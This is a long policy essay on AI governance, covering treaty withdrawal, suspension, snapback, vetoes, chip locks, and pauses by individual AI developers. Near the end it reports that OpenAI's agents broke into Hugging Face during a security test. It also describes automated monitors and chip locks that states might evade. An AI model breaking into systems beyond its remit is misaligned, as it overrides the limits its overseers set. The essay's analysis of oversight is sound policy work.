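Former national security adviser Jake Sullivan estimates that China's best models trail American ones by about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). An American government testing centre put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. A pause would freeze the gap at its size on the day the pause began, and that size can change quickly. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and had dropped to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

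A six-month gap does not mean that China would draw level six months after leaving. A follower advances partly by its own research and partly by copying the leader, and once the leader stops there is less and less to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula for the simplest case:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. With a six-month gap, u = 3.9 and δ = 0.13, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up. Gan took the 12-month figure, which is not a measurement, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, and calculated that it would imply that copying initially provides about 80% of the follower's progress.

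Gan's more useful result is that a follower catches up faster the later it breaks out of the pause. Gan assumes that both countries' AI models stay frozen during the pause while the countries' computing power doubles every six months. The follower's catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

A notice period is less effective if the follower's computing power grows while it waits. Suppose the follower gives twelve months' notice on the first day of the pause, keeps its chips and obeys the rules until the notice expires. It then needs 8.6 months to catch a leader that remains paused, so the leader has 20.6 months in all. Without any notice, the leader would have had 12 months, so the twelve-month wait adds only 8.6. A production cap would preserve more of the benefit.

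The result also depends on how similar the two countries are. Gan calculates that a follower with as much computing power as the leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, even at the start of the pause. If the two countries' models are equally good, whichever restarts first immediately takes the lead.

If the country that leads in AI leaves the agreement, each month of training after its exit extends its lead. The notice period gives the follower time to bargain, recruit allies or prepare its own programme, but not to catch up, because the follower must obey the same limits until it too can leave. A long notice period therefore protects an American lead from a Chinese exit better than it protects China from an American exit. A Chinese negotiator would have good grounds to demand a further safeguard, such as a say over American chips.

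The other members can limit the first state's head start by giving notice themselves. If they do so a month after it does, they are bound for only a month longer. They can also give notice as a precaution and revoke it before it takes effect. A state loses little by doing this under Finke's proposal. Under the MIRI draft, a second state that gave notice would have to surrender its chips as well, and would become weaker than if it had done nothing. A treaty could avoid this problem by letting the remaining members suspend their limits on the day the first state leaves, but one exit would then be more likely to start a race.

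### States without chips, and secretive states

Most members of an AI treaty would own few advanced chips. Such a state can leave with almost no difficulty because it has nothing to remove, but its exit threatens nobody unless it can obtain chips elsewhere. When a major power leaves, a state with few chips gets the same twelve months' warning as everyone else but can do little with that time. It can join sanctions or give diplomatic support to the other major power, but it has no training programme to restart.

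A few countries in the supply chain are in a different position. South Korean companies are among the three dominant makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced processors. If either country left the MIRI agreement, it would have to give up equipment that the other members need for their permitted chips. This would hurt the remaining members too, so they might prefer to negotiate rather than insist on removing the equipment.

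The state that leaves chooses the date. It can finish its lawful preparations first and give notice when its rivals are busy with an election or a war. The others begin their response with whatever plans they already have. Secrecy increases this advantage. Leaks, hearings and company statements would probably signal an American exit months in advance. If Congress copied the NATO law and required 180 days' notice to its committees, a rival could learn of the plan half a year before the treaty's notice period began. China's leadership could decide in private and reveal the decision only when it gave notice.

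Secrecy also makes it harder to know how far ahead the others are. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* gives estimates of three to seven months for the gap, and quotes a security executive, Carlos Perez, who warns that China has models it has not released. The real gap may be smaller or larger than public tests suggest. A treaty could reduce this uncertainty by requiring each state to declare its unreleased models when it joins and again when it gives notice.

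Openness may slow the response as well. According to The Cipher Brief, China can put its technology companies to military use immediately, while the United States needs legislation. This contrast is too simple, because American presidents have broad emergency powers over trade and industry. But if an American response did require a new law, four months would be very little time to pass one, and twelve might not be enough.

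### Enforcing the removal duty

A state with no wish to race might well surrender its chips when it leaves, but one that wants to build superintelligence will try to keep them. The MIRI draft requires a departing state to remove its chips during the twelve-month notice period but sets no dates within it. A state acting in bad faith could agree to everything, keep its chips until the last week and then refuse. This would be harder if it had to remove a quarter of its chips every three months, because the other states would discover a refusal after three months and still have about ten months left before it could complete the 10^26 run. Even a duty that nobody can enforce is useful, because a state that fails to comply reveals its intentions.

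The United States and China could also veto short-notice inspections of their own sites in the months after giving notice of withdrawal, when the other members would most want to inspect them. Both sit on the Executive Council, which must agree unanimously to any such inspection, and the draft's withdrawal article does not suspend the vote of a member that has given notice.

If a state keeps its chips, the remaining members can turn to Protective Actions under Article XII of the draft. Any member may act on its own if it has credible evidence that another state is developing superintelligence in breach of the main articles, or imminently intends to. Except in an emergency, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council must come first. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the Executive Council reviews the action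 afterwards. Members agree not to retaliate against a measured action, but a state that has left may consider itself free to do so because it is no longer a member.

As precedents for sabotage and force, Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. For North Korea, which did, the precedent they cite is sanctions. A strike on American or Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war, so the threat of one is least believable against the two states most able to build superintelligence.

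Enforcement is more realistic against smaller states. Most depend on imported chips, which wear out and become obsolete, so a state without new supplies would lose capacity every year. The duty to remove chips is therefore likely to hold for countries that could not have raced for long anyway. It is likely to fail for the United States or China unless the other has some physical control over the chips before the notice arrives.

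### Keeping the chips in third countries

Scher and colleagues suggest, as an alternative to their own text, that states could keep key AI infrastructure in third countries from the start, so that others could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew. They also suggest hardware locks that would stop new chips from working unless several parties kept renewing their approval.

Under Plan A, as Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada, next to the United States. Each side's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep running. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it could stop the messages and destroy the data centres in Mongolia. The United States could do the same in Canada if China broke it.

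This arrangement shortens the response from the months that sanctions or a rival training programme would take to perhaps hours or days, without lengthening the warning. A notice period would then matter much less, because the departing state would lose its chips as soon as it stopped cooperating. The arrangement would also partly solve the problem of a nuclear-armed state leaving, since stopping a message is a far smaller step than bombing a rival's territory.

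Under this arrangement, the host countries would gain great influence over both powers and would need protection against bribery, threats and invasion. Moving the data centres would mean building new ones, which would take four to twelve months each at the fastest rates Finke cites. The side that moved first would be exposed until the other caught up. Secret clusters at home would also be worth more, because they would be the only chips the rival could not switch off.

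### Whether states would sign

Strict exit terms protect members from one another, but they can also deter governments from joining, because any government may later want to leave. In the earlier example, a government with an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of a loss joined because an exit clause cut the loss to 15. It would break even at a loss of 40, because 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. If leaving also meant losing its chips and its right to build new ones, the loss might rise above 40, in which case it would stay out.

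The loss of AI services to hospitals, banks and businesses, and the prospect of falling permanently behind, matter more than the loss of the chips themselves. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost some $3 billion, which the United States or China could easily afford. The government might also have to compensate the companies that own the chips, as the US Constitution requires when the government takes private property.

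*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a similar objection to Plan A. It argues that a government that signs gives its main rival the power to cripple its economy, a definite risk, in return for protection against an AI disaster, a more diffuse one. If the United States relied on chips more than China did, China could gain by having both sides' chips destroyed, and American leaders would foresee this. The critique adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether a dangerous AI project was under way.

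One of Plan A's writers replies that a country falling behind has more reason to want a deal than the leader does. This is a fair answer for China if the gap grows, but it implies that the United States would be reluctant, and the treaty needs both countries. Timing is also a problem, because a government is most willing to accept strict exit terms when it is unsure whether it will be ahead or behind, and that uncertainty shrinks as one country's lead becomes clear.

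Replacing the chips during the treaty might be easier to accept than confiscating them at the end. Three Berkeley professors from the group behind October's hardware pause explain in Mint that states would gradually retire their older training chips as factories switched to chips that only run approved models. A state that left after the changeover could keep its AI services, but it would need new chips before it could train a frontier model, so rebuilding would take a long time even if the state refused to cooperate while leaving. The weak point is the existing stock of training chips. The professors acknowledge that the pause might not last without a sufficiently complete census of these chips. Until their retirement is well advanced, the notice period would still provide most of the warning.

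## One state's power to block or suspend

A state that withdraws from an AI treaty has to wait months before its obligations end, and it loses its say over what the other members do. It can sometimes gain more by staying. A member may suspend its own obligations after another member breaks the rules, restore old restrictions by filing a complaint, or withhold consent that others need before they can train a model.

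### Suspension after a breach

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, in the text from Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1980), lets states suspend a treaty after a *material breach*. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one may suspend it or end it. If it has more, the options depend on who responds:

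| Who responds | Under what condition | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| All the other parties together | They agree unanimously | Suspend or end the treaty, either towards the violator or among everyone |
| A party that the breach specially affects | The breach harms it in particular | Suspend the treaty between itself and the violator |
| Any other party | The treaty is of a kind in which one party's material breach radically changes every party's position | Suspend the treaty for itself, towards everyone |

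The rule for a specially affected party works when states owe duties to each other in pairs. If China turned away American inspectors, the United States could turn away Chinese ones, and inspections elsewhere would continue. A limit on training cannot be suspended between just two states, because if the United States answered a Chinese breach by training a model above the limit, the model would affect every member.

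The rule on radical change avoids this problem. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the article, had disarmament treaties in mind. When several states give up a weapon and one secretly builds it, the others face the danger they joined to avoid, and their own restraint makes it worse. Each of them may therefore suspend the treaty for itself, without the others' agreement and without showing that it has suffered more than they have.

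An AI treaty would probably qualify if its members held back frontier training mainly so that no rival got ahead. Suspension would then let a state restore its position by resuming its own training. If the members instead feared, as MIRI does, that any superintelligence would escape human control, a second training programme would protect nobody. The legal conditions would still be met, but a government that accepted MIRI's view would have no good reason to suspend.

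The right to suspend would be very useful to a government that wanted to leave anyway. Under the MIRI draft, withdrawal takes twelve months and the withdrawing state loses its chips. A state that suspended its obligations under Article 60 could claim the right to keep its chips, and the United States or China would also keep its seat on the Executive Council. The notice procedure in Article 65 applies to suspension as well as withdrawal, but a state that has given no notice can still cite the breach later if others accuse it of a violation.

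The threshold for using the right may also be low. Whether a breach is material depends on whether the provision is essential, and the definition does not include the severity of the violation. Lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation is enough, so a training run 1% over the limit could start a serious dispute. Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules on breach, and an AI treaty should do so. It could state how large a violation must be, who must confirm it, and which obligations the other states may then suspend.

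The MIRI draft has no such rules. If its Executive Council finds a violation, the council can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. None of these measures releases the other members from their limits, so a state that wanted release would have to rely on the general law.

### Russia and New START

Russia showed in 2023 that a state can suspend an arms control treaty that has no suspension clause. New START, a 2010 treaty, limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and provided for inspections and data exchanges. It allowed either country to withdraw with three months' notice. President Putin announced on February 21 that Russia was suspending its participation, and he signed a law confirming the suspension a week later.

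Russia's foreign ministry accused the United States of a material breach and argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed, largely because of American support for Ukraine. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. A month earlier, it had accused Russia of violating the treaty by refusing to let inspections resume after the pandemic.

Russia's case for suspending New START was weak, since arming Ukraine did not violate any limit in the treaty. But no court had the power to rule on it, so each government acted on its own interpretation of the treaty.

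Russia said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers, but it stopped the inspections and data exchanges. The United States responded by withholding its half-yearly data in March, then stopping most notifications and revoking Russian inspectors' visas in June. The treaty expired in February 2026 without either side resuming inspections.

A similar suspension would do more damage to an AI treaty. Satellites can count missile silos and watch submarine bases, so each side still had some evidence about the other's nuclear forces. They can also find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are running an old model or training a new one. A state that suspended only the inspections would therefore be free to do much of what it could do after leaving the treaty, while still claiming to respect the compute limit.

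Article 72 of the Vienna Convention offers some protection by barring states from acts that would obstruct a suspended treaty's resumption. A large training run would arguably be such an act, because even if the state deleted the resulting model before returning to the treaty, the others could not be sure that it had kept no copy. An AI treaty could reduce the danger by stating that inspections continue even when a member suspends its limits, so that the others would at least know what that member was developing.

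### Snapback under Resolution 2231

Under a snapback clause, one state's complaint leads to a definite result by a fixed date. The best-known example comes from the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia and the European Union. Western governments wanted the UN's sanctions to return quickly if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could normally veto a resolution to impose them.

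The Security Council's solution was to make the return of sanctions the default. The text of Resolution 2231, in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), sets out these steps:

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" of the commitments. This starts a 30-day clock.
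2. Any Council member may submit a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If none does so within 10 days, the Council's president must submit one.
3. The Council votes on the draft before the 30 days are over.
4. If the Council does not adopt the draft, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.
5. The state that complained can halt the process before then by telling the Council that the issue is resolved.

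A Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Because the vote is on continuing sanctions relief, a permanent member that wants sanctions can veto the draft. Russia and China cannot use their own vetoes to preserve the relief.

The complaining state does not have to prove its case. The Council says only that it intends to consider the views of the states involved and any opinion from the deal's advisory board. The other participants relied on the complainant's own strong interest in keeping the deal, which a complaint could destroy because Iran had said it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments.

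The process is also hard to reverse. One state can bring the sanctions back in 30 days, but lifting them again requires a new Council resolution. Any permanent member can veto that resolution and so keep the sanctions in place indefinitely.

### Who had standing to complain

The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, more than two years after President Trump withdrew the country from the deal. A week earlier, the Council had rejected an American proposal to extend an arms embargo on Iran, with only the Dominican Republic joining the United States in favor. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo then notified the Council of Iranian non-performance.

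The United States based its argument on paragraph 10 of the resolution, which lists it among the "JCPOA participants" (JCPOA stands for Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the deal's full name). Nobody had amended the paragraph, so the administration claimed that the United States still had the right to complain. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected this argument. In their view, a state that had publicly ended its participation was no longer a participant, even if the paragraph still listed it.

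The Council's president took no action on the complaint, and nobody put a draft resolution to the vote. The United States could have vetoed the draft, so a vote would have favoured it. The other members refused to hold one and treated the complaint as if it had never started the 30-day period. After 30 days, the United States declared that the sanctions had returned. Almost no other government agreed, and the Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021.

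France, Germany and Britain were still in the deal when they complained on August 28, 2025. Each made its own notification, according to a draft resolution on the Jewish Virtual Library website, although one would have been enough. The right to complain was due to expire in October, which put pressure on them to use it. *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the three governments acted after failing to agree with Iran on an extension.

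They still tried to bargain during the 30 days. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* describes an offer to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. The two sides reached no agreement.

On September 19, the Council voted on continuing the sanctions relief. The United Nations recorded four votes in favour, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, with nine against and two abstentions. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later, the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions until April 2026, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025).

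The German Federal Foreign Office confirmed that the six resolutions took effect again at 8 p.m. New York time on September 27. *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* (Nichols, 2025) reports that they include an arms embargo, a ban on uranium enrichment, and asset freezes. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored resolutions, arguing that the three European countries had no right to complain because they had broken their own commitments and skipped the deal's dispute procedure.

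The clause had the same wording in 2020 and 2025, but only in 2025 did enough other governments accept that the complainant had standing. An AI treaty with a snapback clause should therefore say whether a state may still complain after it has given notice of withdrawal, suspended its obligations or broken the rules itself. A state that no longer accepts the limits should probably lose the right to complain. A past violation is a harder case, because a state could escape complaints by first accusing every possible complainant of some minor breach. It would be safer to remove the right only after an independent body had confirmed a serious violation.

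Snapback would suit a treaty that raised its compute limit in steps, as Finke envisages. If one member complained that another was abusing the new limit, the old one would return unless the members voted to keep the new one. But thirty days would be too long to wait. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so a state that started one on the day of the complaint would finish just before the old limit returned. Restoring the limit would not remove the model, so the treaty would have to freeze large runs during those thirty days.

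### Vetoes in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft lets either the United States or China stop a training run without making any accusation. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be present at the site of any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and both must approve it in writing before it starts. Either may refuse or require changes. The inspectors must check that the run uses only techniques on an approved list, but the draft does not limit their reasons for refusing or provide an appeal. It also sets no deadline, so an inspector can block a run by doing nothing.

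This power extends to every member's territory. If an Indian company wanted to train a medium-sized medical model, a Chinese inspector could refuse approval to protect a Chinese competitor. The United States could answer such a refusal by blocking Chinese training runs, and the threat of retaliation should restrain both countries. India has no inspector whose approval the others need, so it would have to rely on diplomacy.

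Elsewhere in the draft, a single refusal can have the opposite effect:

| Decision | Who can prevent it | Result of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The US or Chinese inspector | The run does not start |
| Exempting a larger run that the technical body considers safe | Any Council member | The run remains prohibited |
| Selling chip-making equipment to another member | Any Council member | The sale does not go ahead |
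| Pausing a run that shows worrying signs | Any Council member | The run continues |
| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | Any Council member | Inspectors stay out |
| Finding that a state has broken the agreement | Any Council member | The Council imposes no penalty |

A refusal leaves things as they were, so it restrains AI development that needs approval but protects development when approval is needed to stop or investigate it. The United States or China could therefore block anyone else from starting a medium-sized training run and also block an inspection of its own suspected violation.

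The draft's procedure for finding violations has an especially serious weakness. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaint goes to the Executive Council. The Council acts only by consensus, and the draft makes no exception when the accused state is a member. The United States and China could therefore each veto a finding against themselves and avoid the penalties that depend on such a finding.

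Scher and colleagues accept these vetoes for two reasons. Powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their security interests, and each great power would also run its own verification. The technical body would have to give both powers all the information it held. If one power vetoed an inspection, the other would still have its own intelligence and would probably treat the veto as a sign of guilt.

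These are good reasons for a veto over new rules, but weaker ones for a veto over inspections. Scher and colleagues model their short-notice inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours. The United States and China both accepted that rule. The precedent is limited because no state used the procedure in the convention's first 25 years, and an American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. But a president who used that law would have to defy the convention openly, whereas the MIRI draft would allow the refusal.

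The AI treaty could adopt the same default. An inspection would proceed unless the Council agreed by consensus to cancel it, so the accused state could not block it alone. False accusations would do more harm under this rule, because inspectors might see commercial or military secrets. The draft already limits that harm by capping short-notice inspections at 20 a year in each country and giving the inspected state a say over who the inspectors are. The state should only be able to choose from a list agreed in advance, or its say over inspectors would become another veto.

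### Chips that need several states' keys

A state can ignore a veto that exists only on paper. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers using AI chips to enforce it. A secure processor attached to each chip would let it run only with valid digital signatures from the required governments. Each government would sign with a secret key, and the processor would check the signature with the matching public key.

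*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design for such a lock. Each chip would contain thousands of separate security blocks, so that an attacker could not unlock the chip by disabling one part of it. The blocks would check that a licence was genuine and generate random numbers to prevent anyone from reusing an old one.

One state's power to stop a chip depends on how many signatures the chip needs. If it needs a licence from every major power, any one of them can switch it off by withholding its signature. If a licence from any one of them is enough, the chip stops only when they all refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest the first arrangement to preserve the balance of power and the second to protect against abuse.

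They expect states to use a mutual veto mainly for bargaining. A country falling behind could threaten to withhold its licences unless the leading country slowed down or shared its technology. They compare this to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which rivals deter each other from racing by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

A state could also threaten to withhold its signature for any other purpose. China might refuse to sign until the United States changed its policy on Taiwan, or the United States might demand trade concessions. As under Plan A, the threat would be more believable from the side that relied less on AI. Aarne and Petrie accept that a veto gives its holders leverage and that some might use it to extract excessive concessions.

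#### Rules that expire

Governments could also share control over the rules that chips enforce, such as a ban on training above a certain size. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a small group of major states or blocs, the *approvers*, must all sign any update to the rules. Each update expires after a limited time, such as three months. If the owner has not installed a new one by then, the chip locks.

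Expiry dates change the effect of a veto. If the rules were permanent, an approver could keep the old ones in force by refusing to sign an update, so the approver most willing to take risks could block every tightening. If the rules expire, a refusal eventually stops all the chips, including the approver's own. Resolution 2231 was similar in that a failed vote also ended the existing arrangement.

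The lifetime of an update determines how quickly the veto works. A state that refuses the day after a three-month update takes effect must wait almost three months before the chips stop. A one-month lifetime would shorten the wait but require twelve renewals a year. At each renewal, a cyberattack, a lost key or a political crisis could prevent an approver from signing, and every chip might stop without anyone intending it. Hospitals and banks that depended on AI would then lose service along with the research laboratories.

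#### When one state escapes the lock

An approver that secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign the next update, which would disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running. Aarne and Petrie think this danger might lead important states to reject the whole system.

Their model of two rival powers shows what is at stake. It gives a state a value of 1 if the agreement holds, 1.5 if it wins an AI race, and 0 if it loses or the race ends in catastrophe. If c is the chance of catastrophe and p is the chance that the first state to defect wins, defection pays when:

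1.5 × (1 − c) × p > 1

With a 10% chance of catastrophe, a state gains by defecting only if it has more than a 74% chance of winning. If it can also switch off its rival's chips, its chance of winning might be close to 100%. Defection is then worth 1.35, compared with 1 for cooperation, and cooperation is better only if the chance of catastrophe exceeds one in three. The chance of catastrophe might also fall, since a rival without chips cannot race. These numbers are illustrative, but a shared lock could make an agreement less stable in this way if one side can break the lock.

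For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable. Under such an agreement, the United States could resume training as soon as it discovered a Chinese violation. If its chips enforced shared rules, it would first have to find a way to unlock them while China's lead grew.

#### Limiting the damage

One remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the current rules when they cannot all agree on new ones. If one signature were enough for an extension, no single state could shut down the system. But a state could then publicly approve stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres. Chips could report which rules they were using, but the state might claim to have lost the chips that were still using the old ones.

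Requiring a majority for an extension makes this kind of cheating harder but allows a different form of coercion. With three approvers, two could together refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that the device holding each government's key could number everything it signs, so a government could not secretly approve two conflicting sets of rules. They leave the details to further research.

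A better way to limit accidents is for chips to fall back on restricted use when their rules expire. They could still run approved models and do small computations, but not develop frontier AI. Aarne and Petrie call this a *baseline ruleset* and expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions. A simpler alternative is to separate research chips from those that provide services, and give other states a veto over only the research chips. A veto would then pause AI development without shutting down hospital systems, and a state would have less power to extort its rivals. Inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody used the service chips for research.

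None of this is ready for a treaty. Finke assumes that signatories will not have shared keys, and regards an agreement with shared keys as the more favourable case. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip controls secure against governments would take two to five years to develop, and say they know of no significant progress since. Building enough new chips could take another four years, though they think engineers could modify existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where they were. A treaty signed before such controls are ready would have to rely on inspectors and on governments obeying a refusal.

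## Pauses and declarations by a single developer

A company can stop its own training run without a treaty or a vote. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that describes when they would hold a model back. The policies are voluntary, and a company can remove its duty to pause by rewriting its own. A developer's declaration can also affect another party's rights. For several years OpenAI had the right to declare that it had built human-level AI, which would have ended its largest investor's access to the new technology.

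### What the safety policies require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained the clearest duty to pause. Its first version, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outpaced its safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

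Anthropic dropped this duty when it updated its policy on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the update the policy's most significant yet. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has three narrower commitments, all of which depend on competitors:

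| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay its own work? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
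| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay if a competitor is close behind and cannot show that its models are safe, although Anthropic promises to "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The first two commitments also require good evidence about other companies' unreleased models, which those companies have strong reasons to keep secret.

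A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at double its usual rate, or for Anthropic to expect that it will, with automation as a plausible main cause. This test is demanding, because if ordinary progress multiplies the effective computing power behind AI by nine each year, doubling that rate would multiply it by 81.

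Anthropic announced on November 10, 2026, that it had met the most serious threshold in its policy, "based on what we expect from future models". The announcement did not create a definite duty to stop. The first two commitments concern a model that Anthropic has built or is about to build. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a day earlier and did not consider that model to have met the threshold, so it is unclear whether these commitments apply yet. Even if they do, the first applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the leading American companies as often only a few months apart.

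Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether development may continue. If they want to go ahead largely because rivals already create similar risks, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. This check is useful because rivals' behaviour is the excuse a company under pressure is most likely to use. But the board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

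OpenAI's written duty is stricter. Its *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be good enough at that level. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

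OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Google DeepMind promised in its first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) to pause deployment or further development, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. The September 2025 version relies more on a *safety case*, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Internal review bodies assess the case before the company releases a model with dangerous capabilities, and before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Google DeepMind says its adoption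 of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

### The pauses of 2026

In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability, under its framework, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test.

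OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model gets rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it studied smaller ones. Many other Astra jobs stopped until engineers could move them to more secure systems, but some training and testing continued.

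OpenAI responded to a possible Critical model with selective pauses rather than a general halt, and decided to rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the critical thresholds date from 2023, so there were good reasons to revisit them. But outsiders can place little trust in a threshold that the company revises just as a model reaches it.

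OpenAI also has a trigger much lower in the organisation. Automated monitors watch models as they train and use tools, and alert the safety, security and research teams to any likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

Under this rule, doubt leads to a pause. In the MIRI draft, by contrast, a run that shows worrying signs continues if the United States or China vetoes the order to stop it. OpenAI can tolerate the stricter default because each pause affects a single job, so a false alarm wastes only hours of work. The monitoring already adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

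Anthropic's own pause followed in November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

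Smaller research projects are continuing during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day version of the legal waiting period Amodei has proposed. During those 14 days, the company may use a new model for safety and security work but not to improve later models.

A six-week pause is a substantial sacrifice for a company whose lead may be only three months. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore shown that a leading developer can slow down alone, at least for weeks. Their pauses are weak evidence of whether either would accept a year's delay, during which it could lose customers, staff and investors.

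### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic set out its position on longer pauses in a June 2026 essay on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI. Lawfare quotes the company as expecting to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and it could verify that they had. The reason for not pausing first, according to its Responsible Scaling Policy, is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

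The more rivals learn from a developer, the weaker its case for carrying on rather than pausing. Gan's calculation implied that a trailing country copies the leader heavily. If American companies copy one another as much, a pause by the leading company would also slow its rivals. A company in third place has a better case for carrying on, because few others would be copying its work.

If every developer promises to pause once the others have verifiably paused, they can all keep the promise without any of them pausing. To prevent this, they would need to agree on a starting date and on someone to verify that everyone has paused.

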